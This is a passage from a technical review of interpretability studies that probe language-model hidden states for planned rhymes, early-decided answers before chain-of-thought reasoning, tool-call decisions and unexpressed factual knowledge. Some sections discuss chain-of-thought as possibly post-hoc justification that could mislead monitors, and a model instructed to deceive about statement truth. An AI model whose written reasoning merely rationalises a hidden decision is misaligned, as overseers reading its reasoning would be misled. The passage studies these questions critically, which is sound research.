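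Another experiment probed for two of the attributes throughout the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The paper interprets this as a broad plan, followed by local, word-by-word writing and a final return to the plan. But the probes used at every later position seem to be the ones trained on the prompt. Such a probe can fail at a later position because the hidden states there have a different form, even if a probe trained at that position would succeed. The model also keeps the hidden states from the prompt, so it can follow a plan without copying it into every later position.

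For sampled responses, Dong and colleagues suggest averaging each attribute over about ten samples or training the probe to predict the whole distribution. Either would remove much of the sampling noise from the target. In the 70/30 example, a probe that learned the model's exact probabilities would still have an average loss of 0.88 bits per sampled word, but it would predict the distribution perfectly.

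### Eight tokens ahead in prose and verse

In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui tested how far ahead linear probes can predict tokens in ordinary text. They had models continue passages from the Pile, the text collection also used to train GPT-J, and trained a separate probe for each layer and distance ahead, $k$. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell steadily with distance. By $k=8$, it was no better at any layer than a baseline that uses only word frequencies.

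Ma and Rui conclude that hidden states do not generally hold such information about distant tokens, but their probes are too poorly trained to support this. A softmax over the full vocabulary has 0.8 to 1.4 billion weights in these models. The validation set had about 21,000 tokens from 200 passages, so the 1,000 training passages probably gave about 105,000. Many words in the vocabulary would never have appeared as a target. The result is a lower bound near zero on the information about the eighth token, and a better probe might raise it.

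In a test on rhyming couplets, the models read a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and wrote a second line to rhyme with it. The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. A linear probe at the line break predicted it far better than the corresponding probe had predicted the eighth token of ordinary text, even though it was trained on only 1,000 couplets.

Part of that difference must come from the target, because only a few words rhyme with "fright" and a poem is more likely to end on "night" than on most of the others, so the first line narrows the choice a great deal. Comparing positions is fairer because the target stays the same. In the largest models, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the words after it, even though those words are closer to the rhyme and their hidden states depend on more of the text. In Gemma-3, the largest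 gap at any layer between the line break and the first word after it grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

The probes may still be decoding only information about the first line. If the model copies the sound of "fright" to the line break, a probe can learn which words usually rhyme with it, even if the model has not chosen one. To test whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui replaced hidden states with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word. For replacements at all layers of one position, the table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the new word.

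| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30 while the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63 per cent at layer 33. Most of the line-break effect went through five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only the information that passed through these heads changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time. The experiment used five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain (the 95 per cent interval around the 63 per cent figure is 48 to 78 per cent), but the contrast with the other models is large.

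Probes can decode information about the rhyme from the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, but this information has almost no effect on what the models write. Both models apparently attend to the original rhyme word when they produce the rhyme.

Other studies of rhyme disagree about how common planning is, partly because they define it differently. Maar et al., in *What's the Plan?* (2026), call implicit planning universal. In models from 1 billion parameters upwards, they changed the rhyme by adding a vector to the hidden states at the end of the first line. According to Ma and Rui, in most of the open models this worked at the line's last word. Intervening there changes the word the second line must rhyme with, so the rhyme would change even in a model that chose it at the last moment. Maar et al. also found that the words leading up to the rhyme changed, which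 is better evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require that the planned word shape the text before it to count as planning. In Qwen3 models, they found features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", that caused the model to write "an" rather than "a". When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

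*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed criteria. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. A feature counts as a plan if the model's output step links it to a later word, and if suppressing it early removes that word and changes both the next token and some token between the two. When Gemma-2-2B completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", no feature met these criteria. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a similar prompt, had "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line.

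In programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B planned only some of the time. When it had to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the later index "1" was already active as it wrote the comma after the list's name. Suppressing the feature made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The negative result for the poem is less certain than this positive one, because a plan could be stored in features that the output step does not link to the planned word.

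### Mutual information between learned codes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, propose measuring information about the future without probes. They object that a probe's loss depends on how variable the target is. For example, a probe reaches zero loss on a target that is always zero, even though no hidden state holds any information about it.

They illustrate this with a number $X$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 and a target that equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. They put the mutual information at 1.66 bits, but for a continuous $X$ it is infinite, because half the time the target reveals $X$ to unlimited precision. A discrete version avoids the problem. Let $X$ be uniform on eight nonzero values. Given $X$, the target is equally likely to be $X$ or 0, so even a perfect probe has a loss of 1 bit. The target is 0 with probability $\tfrac12$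 and takes each other value with probability $\tfrac1{16}$, so its entropy is

$$H(Y)=\tfrac12\times1+8\times\tfrac1{16}\times4=2.5\text{ bits},$$

and the mutual information is $2.5-1=1.5$ bits.

| Target | Entropy | Loss of the best probe | Entropy minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X$ half the time, otherwise 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The constant target looks better encoded when the targets are ranked by loss, but subtracting the loss from the entropy gives the right answer for both. The objection therefore applies to raw loss, not to the lower bound that Pimentel and colleagues derived from it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also point out that V-information can depend on the target's units. This is true of regression with a fixed variance, but not of probes that predict tokens.

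Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' own method compresses hidden states into codes. An encoder network turns a block of hidden states into one vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. The entry's position in the list is the code, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the block from the entry. In the main experiments, one of 256 codes represented all the prefix's hidden states below the last layer, and one of 64 codes represented the last-layer state that determines a later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information from these counts.

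They applied this to small transformers trained on artificial tasks. For sentences from an invented grammar, the prefix's information about the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the model read a shuffled list of a graph's connections and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On short routes, the prefix held more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. Each graph also contained a second correct route, which the model did not write, and a dead end. The prefix held 7.6 times as much information about this second route as about the dead end when routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer.

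The codes discard much of the information in the hidden states. On the short path-finding task, the encoder reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 0.75 times the size of the original. For the other tasks, it was 0.47 and 0.59 times. By the data-processing inequality, two codes cannot share more information than the hidden states they came from, so the true mutual information between codes is also only a lower bound on the mutual information between hidden states.

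Which information the codes keep also depends on the training objective. Suppose a hidden state consists of nine independent numbers. Eight are each $+10$ or $-10$, and the ninth, which is $+1$ or $-1$, alone determines a later token. With 256 codes, the best reconstruction records the eight large numbers exactly and ignores the ninth. The code then has no information about the later token, although a linear probe could read it from the hidden state almost without loss. Like a probe, the encoder selects which information to use, but it is trained to reconstruct the hidden state rather than to predict the target.

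Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that the absolute values mean little and compare only values obtained with the same codes. However, a code may preserve what matters for the next token better than what matters for the tenth. The measured information would then fall with distance even if the hidden states held equal information about both tokens. Subtracting or dividing two lower bounds has this problem whether they come from codes or from probes. In a test with artificial labels whose mutual information was known, the codes ranked the cases correctly, and the estimates came closer to the true values as the number of codes grew.

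For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two-layer probes on all the prefix's hidden states. These clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, and the researchers write that this limits what a linear probe could extract. But one fitted probe's accuracy doesn't limit what another could extract, and a linear probe on a single well-chosen hidden state might do better.

Counting pairs of codes adds a sampling error. If two codes are independent, their true mutual information is zero, but the estimate is never negative and is almost always positive. For large samples, the average excess is

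$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln2}\text{ bits}$$

with $K_X$ and $K_Y$ codes and $N$ examples. With 256 and 64 codes, this is 0.12 bits for 100,000 examples and 0.012 for a million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give the bias a negative sign, so their correction adds the excess a second time instead of removing it. They had millions of examples for the artificial tasks and found that the correction made almost no difference, so the mistake probably did little harm.

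A second slip changes a conclusion. In a model trained on web text, they asked how much the earlier positions in a block of 16 tokens add to the last position when predicting the next token. If $A$ is the code for the earlier positions, $B$ the code for the last one and $C$ the code for the state that determines the token, the answer is

$$I(A;C\mid B)=I(A,B;C)-I(B;C).$$

They subtracted $I(A;C)$ instead, which gives the information that the last position adds to the earlier ones. The result was about 0.3, where the largest value in the experiment is 1. A value this small suggests that the earlier positions already hold much of the information, but the researchers took it as a sign that the last position holds most of it.

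## Decoding the final answer before it is written, 2025 to 2026

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who monitor these models read the steps to find out how a model reached its answer. But if a probe can predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the steps may only justify an answer the model already had.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $r_{1:t}$ the first $t$ tokens of reasoning and $A$ the answer that the model eventually gives, right or wrong. The experimenter trains a separate probe at each position to predict $A$ from the hidden state there. Some chains of thought are much longer than others, so experimenters often measure position as a fraction of the total length. For a probe class $V$, the score as a function of position estimates

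$$D_V(t)=H_V(A\mid\varnothing)-H_V(A\mid h_\ell^t),$$

although most studies report accuracy or AUROC instead of bits.

Mutual information behaves more simply. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the hidden state at the latest token identifies all the text so far, so

$$I(h_\ell^t;A)=I(x,r_{1:t};A)\le I(x,r_{1:t+1};A).$$

On average, the information about the answer can only grow as the model writes. If a probe scores lower at a later position than at an earlier one, and the drop is not sampling error, the information has become harder for that class of probes to read.

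A probe should therefore be compared with a predictor that reads the text so far. If the model has just written "so B is the only option left", a simple word search can predict the answer. The question itself may also reveal the answer before the reasoning starts, for example when the model has to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism and the sentence puts a laptop in ancient Rome. A baseline that reads only the prompt is a fair comparison at the start, but it becomes too weak as the reasoning accumulates.

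### Answers decoded before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks after the words "Let's think step by step:". The hidden state came from the colon, the last token before the reasoning. The probe direction was the difference between two averages over 500 training questions,

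$$w=\mu_{\mathrm{yes}}-\mu_{\mathrm{no}},$$

and the probe scored each of 500 test questions by the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and $w$. The order of the options was random, so the probe had to predict the content of the answer and not its letter.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning, mean of five models | AUROC of the probe, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 |
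| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 |

Cox and colleagues used the layer with the highest AUROC on the test questions, which raises the scores slightly but cannot explain values near 1. The models sampled their responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could have led to different answers. A nearly perfect score before the reasoning therefore means that the prompt almost determined the answer.

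They conclude that probes do worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. The averages for the four tasks roughly fit this, but the results within logical deduction do not. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24.2 points, and its probe had the highest AUROC, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its probe scored only 0.688. A probe may therefore score low because the model has no good way to answer the question, with or without reasoning.

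The scores near 1 need to be compared with those of a classifier given only the question. Single words could reveal many anachronisms and unacceptable actions. The probe would then be detecting features of the question that predict the answer, which the model might not yet have combined into an answer.

An answer that a probe decodes early can also change. Cox and colleagues tested this on 50 correct responses for each model and task. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a version whose mistake implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers on the anachronisms task for every model, although the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

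In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. They trained logistic probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it was close to 1 by the end. Since the mutual information cannot fall on average, the decision must be harder for a linear probe to read at the point of the drop.

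Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at its end more than 80 per cent of the time, and that the later predictions were almost always correct. When the two differed, either the reasoning had changed the decision or the early probe was wrong.

The text could again explain much of the early score. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools at all. The BFCL test combines two collections of requests: one that none of the available tools can serve, and one of simple requests that they can. A probe could do well by recognising which collection a request came from.

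Boppana and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, probed during the reasoning and found that they could decode the final answers to easy multiple-choice questions early on. They used this to stop the reasoning once the answer was decodable. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tried to reproduce this early decoding with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe was right 29.4 per cent of the time, against 26.7 per cent for always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5 per cent at the end. Both results may be correct, because Han, Kim and Jeon used a smaller model and a probe that saw only 64 tokens at a time. They also tried hard questions from GPQA-Diamond, but the model gave a final answer to only 15 of the 198 within the token limit, too few to analyse.

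### A decision that becomes readable at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, included a text-only baseline. They studied Qwen3-8B as it followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Many of the silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, while the moments to speak came from constructed scenarios. To prevent a probe from succeeding by recognising the source, they trained and tested probes within one type of scenario at a time. They also chose which layer to probe without using the test examples.

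| Predictor of the decision | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the conversation | 0.631 |
| Probe before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Probes at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the reasoning | 0.64–0.68 |
| Probe at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For three quarters of the reasoning, the probes did about as well as the word frequencies. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning first. A probe on the last token of the prompt then reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text, so the method can detect a decision when the hidden state contains it in a linear form.

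The low scores are still only lower bounds. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the probes at different positions had only about 137 training examples, from a total of 196. When the model read full conversations instead of shortened ones, a probe applied before the reasoning modestly beat the text baseline.

Mendi and Bent also found evidence that the first half of the reasoning affects the decision. They cut the reasoning off halfway and had the model decide at once, then compared its decisions with those it made after neutral filler of the same length. The decisions after the real text were closer than those after filler to the ones the model made after its full reasoning. The effect was small but statistically reliable, so some relevant information was probably present halfway through, even though the probe could barely decode it at that point.

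The jump at the end is harder to interpret because the baseline reads only the conversation. By then, the model may have written that it should stay silent, so a classifier that read the reasoning might also score close to 0.976. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may recover what the model has just written.

### The word about to be written

Han and colleagues raise a related objection about words the model has not written yet. Suppose a model solves a puzzle with the words "It could be Bex, but rule 2 excludes her, so the answer is Cato." Just before each name, the hidden state must contain what the model needs to produce that name. Because "Cato" is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer will succeed just before "Cato" even if the model settled on Cato only at that moment.

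They tested this on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which no surface feature reveals which candidate is correct. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 per cent of them, writing its reasoning as ordinary text. The probe compared the hidden state with a vector for each candidate and chose the best match. The probe's accuracy was 0.182, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the answer's name first appeared in the conclusion. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before the name and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

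This curve alone doesn't separate the two explanations, because the word about to appear is the final answer. Han and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the upcoming word and the final answer differ. They took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one, and trained two probes of the same kind on the same hidden states. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, $M_t$, and the other predicted the final answer, $A$.

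The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that has learned only to avoid the right candidate would be correct with probability $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtract both:

$$\Delta=\left[\mathrm{Acc}(M_t)-\mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]-\left[\mathrm{Acc}(A)-\mathbb{E}\tfrac1K\right].$$

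| Model and task | Positions | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The logical deduction row is weaker evidence because too few responses met the original condition, so Han and colleagues had to include places where the model had already named the answer. The pattern on DecisionDepth also appeared before the last layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next candidate was readable from layer 20 of 32 onwards, while accuracy in decoding the final answer stayed close to chance at all five layers they tested.

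To check that the probe could find a final answer if there was one, the researchers added the vector of the correct candidate to the hidden states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy on the final answer rose from 0.221 on the unaltered states to 0.249 with the vector at about a thirtieth of full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.975 at full strength. Any signal like the added vector must therefore be very weak in the unaltered states, but the model could represent its answer in a very different form.

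Han and colleagues also report a case where the final answer was much easier to decode. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the probe had access to the hidden states at all earlier positions in the reasoning. Where the next letter differed from the final one, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628 and the probe for the next letter by 0.230. Even before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.402. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent.

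The imminent-word explanation cannot account for these results. A text baseline might account for some of them, since the reasoning can describe an option without naming its letter. Han and colleagues tested a rule that copies the most recent letter, and it beat the baseline by only 0.175.

This experiment and the DecisionDepth one differ in model, task, positions and probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by running the MMLU method on DecisionDepth, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training loss. A simpler probe had decoded the next candidate from the same model with 96.6 per cent accuracy, though at positions right before the name and with thinking mode off.

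The lower bound still holds despite this objection. One token before the answer, the hidden state does contain information about the final answer, because the next word is the answer. But the score can't show when the model settled on it. This limitation affects the 0.976 in the speaking task and the near-perfect scores at the end of the tool-calling models' reasoning. It does not directly affect the scores at the end of the prompt, where the next word only begins the reasoning. The main alternative explanation for those scores is the text of the prompt.

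### Probes for reasoning failures

A probe can also predict whether the final answer will be correct, which would be useful for deciding when to let a model try again. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. They stopped each wrong solution at many points, had the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the probability of success from step $t$, the best value still to come is

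$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

A solution counts as lost from the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Some solutions are lost from the start and others at a later step. A near miss ends in a wrong answer but is never lost, because its $V_t^*$ stays above 0.1.

A probe trained on final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The hidden states therefore added little to what a simple classifier could learn from the text. For the larger model, the probe still predicted at least a 50 per cent chance of success for 81 per cent of the solutions lost along the way and 47 per cent of the near misses.

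Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates of the continuations as labels for wrong solutions. For the larger model, the original probe scored a solution lost along the way higher than a near miss 76 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the new probe. The two probes also differed in their attention mask, training schedule and weighting of each step, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

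New labels did not help much with finding the step at which a solution was lost. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to locate that step came within two steps of it in 46.3 per cent of cases. A rule that always picks the same fraction of the solution's length came that close in 46.9 per cent, and the probe did not beat it in any of 10 runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two ways of weighting the training loss, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about the step beyond what the solution's length provides.

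Subhnil and colleagues also prove a limit that no choice of label or loss can remove. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of success after some step. In some of the solutions that continue from there and end wrongly, the chance later rises to 40 per cent before the model makes another mistake. In others, it never exceeds 5 per cent. $V_t^*$ is 0.4 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so only the second is already lost. But all of these solutions have the same text up to step $t$, and therefore the same hidden states, so a probe that reads only those states must give the same output for both groups. In general, a function of the text so far can return $V_t^*$ exactly only if

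$$\mathrm{Var}(V_t^*\mid x,r_{1:t})=0.$$

A different label or loss changes which function the probe learns, but it cannot add information to the hidden state. A probe could still predict the average of $V_t^*$, or the probability that the solution is already lost. Subhnil and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't explain why they failed to find the step, because they did not measure this variance and the probe trained on the step read the whole solution. They suspect the cause was noise in the labels, which came from only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step. In addition, for about half of the solutions, the hidden state they stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

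### Steering and ablation as tests of use

To test whether a model uses an early answer, Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both added a multiple of the difference between class averages to the hidden states:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

With $\alpha=1$, this moves the average hidden state of one class to that of the other. Esakkiraja and colleagues used $\alpha$ from 4 to 12, and from 10 to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations are larger. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in 100 held-out cases per direction, with reasoning on.

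| Model and benchmark | $\alpha$ | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 12 | 10 / 49 | 16 / 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 12 | 6 / 26 | 11 / 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 12 | 10 / 11 | 3 / 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 30 | 9 / 58 | 29 / 79 |

The paper's summary gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent, although the lowest value here is 3 per cent. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-calling direction. The written reasoning often adapted to the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available function set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

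These are very large changes, however. At four times the natural difference between the classes, no more than 16 per cent of decisions changed. Both teams also added the vector at every token the model generated, so it acted throughout the reasoning and on the decision. The results show that the model responds to the direction, but not that the hidden state before the reasoning determined the unsteered decision. With reasoning switched off, the vector had fewer tokens to act on, and the strongest steering changed Qwen3-4B's decisions less often. On When2Call, for example, steering towards a call changed 29 per cent of decisions, compared with 62 per cent with reasoning on.

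Cox and colleagues compared steering along the probe direction with steering along random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to it. The random vectors also changed up to about half of the answers, as would be expected if the model had begun answering at random. The probe direction always changed more, most clearly in the two largest models. In some cases the steered model produced only true premises and then an answer that did not follow from them, which could happen if steering mainly affected the final answer.

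Han and colleagues avoided oversized changes by swapping real hidden states. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state before another candidate's name in the same text. The model then wrote the other candidate's name 70 per cent of the time, against 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position, which shows that the state before a name strongly affects the next word. The final answer changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, against 0.3 per cent without a swap. This does not rule out an early answer stored elsewhere, because the model could still work out the answer from the rest of the text.

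Ablation asks the opposite question, whether the output changes when the information is gone. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied it to a probe for the truth of factual statements. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under instructions to deceive, labelled each statement true or false in a single word, without written reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues split the hidden state at layer 20 into the features of a sparse autoencoder, where feature $i$ has an activation $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, and removed a set $S$ of them:

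$$\tilde h=h-\sum_{i\in S}f_i d_i.$$

They ranked the features by how closely $d_i$ aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to $f_i$. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Removing 54 features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27 per cent of the outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 per cent for random ones. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 per cent, so repeated runs with 16 features in every set give a fairer comparison.

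| What they removed | Outputs flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many outputs. A large weight in a probe is therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. The best set of features was chosen partly by how active each feature was. Ranking by alignment ignores activity, but even a perfectly aligned feature has little effect if it is rarely active.

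Tiwari and colleagues also removed the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent of the outputs, so the model uses some of the information the probe reads. Ablating 54 shared features flipped more outputs than this, which suggests that these features also carry information the probe does not read. As with other ablations, the unchanged outputs are harder to interpret. Here, the model may have favoured one answer too strongly for the ablation to change it.

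The steering percentages measure how models respond to a signal several times stronger than the natural one, while the ablation percentages measure how often an output depended on the signal already present. A higher steering percentage is therefore not evidence that tool-calling models rely more on the direction a probe reads. A closer test of an early answer would remove the direction only from the hidden states before the reasoning, then let the model reason without further intervention.

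## What the hidden state holds beyond the present output, 2025 to 2026

If a model answers a question wrongly but a probe recovers the right answer from its hidden state, the state contains information that the answer lacks. But the answer is only a small part of the output, which also includes a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary. Those logits may contain the same information as the hidden state.

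### Hidden state, logits and chosen answer

Let $Y$ be the target, $h$ the last-layer hidden state from which the model computes its logits, $s$ the logits of the candidate answers, and $\hat a$ the candidate with the highest logit. Since $s$ is a function of $h$ and $\hat a$ is a function of $s$, the data-processing inequality gives the chain of conditional entropies in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*:

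$$H(Y\mid h)\le H(Y\mid s)\le H(Y\mid\hat a).$$

The excess of the hidden state over the logits is the information about the target that a reader of the logits would still gain from seeing the hidden state:

$$I(Y;h\mid s)=H(Y\mid s)-H(Y\mid h).$$

The hidden state $h$ holds $H(Y\mid\hat a)-H(Y\mid h)$ more information about $Y$ than the chosen answer $\hat a$ does. This difference also includes any information in the logits that the model loses by picking a single candidate.

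The paper's counterexample shows how much the two quantities can differ. The target $Y$ is a fair bit, the hidden state equals $Y$, and the logits for answers 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Y-2$. The logit for answer 1 is then $-2$ when $Y=0$ and $-1$ when $Y=1$. Both are below the logit for answer 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Y=1$.

| What the reader sees | Remaining uncertainty about the target |
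|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0 bits |
| Logits | 0 bits |
| Chosen answer | 1 bit |

The hidden state holds one bit of information beyond the answer, but none beyond the logits. A probe on the hidden state would be right on every trial that the model gets wrong, but so would a rule that answers 1 whenever the logit for 1 is above $-1.5$.

If $s$ includes the logits for the whole vocabulary, there is normally no excess. A typical model computes these logits by multiplying a hidden state of a few thousand numbers by a matrix with a row for each of 50,000 or more tokens. Unless the matrix's columns are linearly dependent, the logits determine the hidden state exactly, apart from rounding. Any linear probe on the hidden state is then also a linear probe on these logits. An excess can therefore exist only when $s$ covers part of the output, such as the logits of a few candidates or the probability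 of the chosen token.

### A lower bound on the excess over the answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* calls $I(Y;h)$ the available information and $I(Y;\hat a)$ the used information. For any probe $f$,

$$I(Y;h)-I(Y;\hat a)\ge I(Y;f(h))-I(Y;\hat a),$$

so a probe whose predictions carry more information about the target than the model's answers do proves that the model left some of it unused. The bound is valid because only one of the two terms depends on a probe. The answer has a limited number of possible values, so an experimenter with enough trials can estimate $I(Y;\hat a)$ by counting how often each answer occurs with each target. The usual bias of such counts is upward, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

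The paper also suggests using Fano's inequality to estimate the used information from the model's error rate. This is unsafe for measuring the gap because the inequality gives a lower bound on the used information, and subtracting an underestimate makes the gap too large.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, a linear probe recovered the correct value on 73.9 per cent of trials where Qwen2.5-3B had chosen a wrong one. If the 50 or so candidates were equally likely to be correct, Fano's inequality implies that the hidden state held at least 3.35 of a possible 5.64 bits about the correct value. The model's wrong answer rules out one candidate, which is worth about 0.03 bits. On these trials, the hidden state therefore held at least 3.3 bits more about the correct value than the answer did, apart from sampling error. The probe used the last layer, so the full logits must contain the same information.

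### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared hidden states with outputs on factual questions. They define how well a model knows a fact by how well some score ranks possible answers. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect one $\tilde a$ to question $q$, the knowledge measured by a score $S$ is

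$$K=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf 1\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right].$$

For example, two correct phrasings and three wrong answers form six correct-wrong pairs, and a score that ranks four of them correctly gives $K = 0.67$. An external score can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

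They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden states of question-answer pairs, trained on about 2,000 other questions. The external scores were the probability the model gave the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked to judge the answer.

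The probe measured more knowledge than any of the external scores in all three models. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

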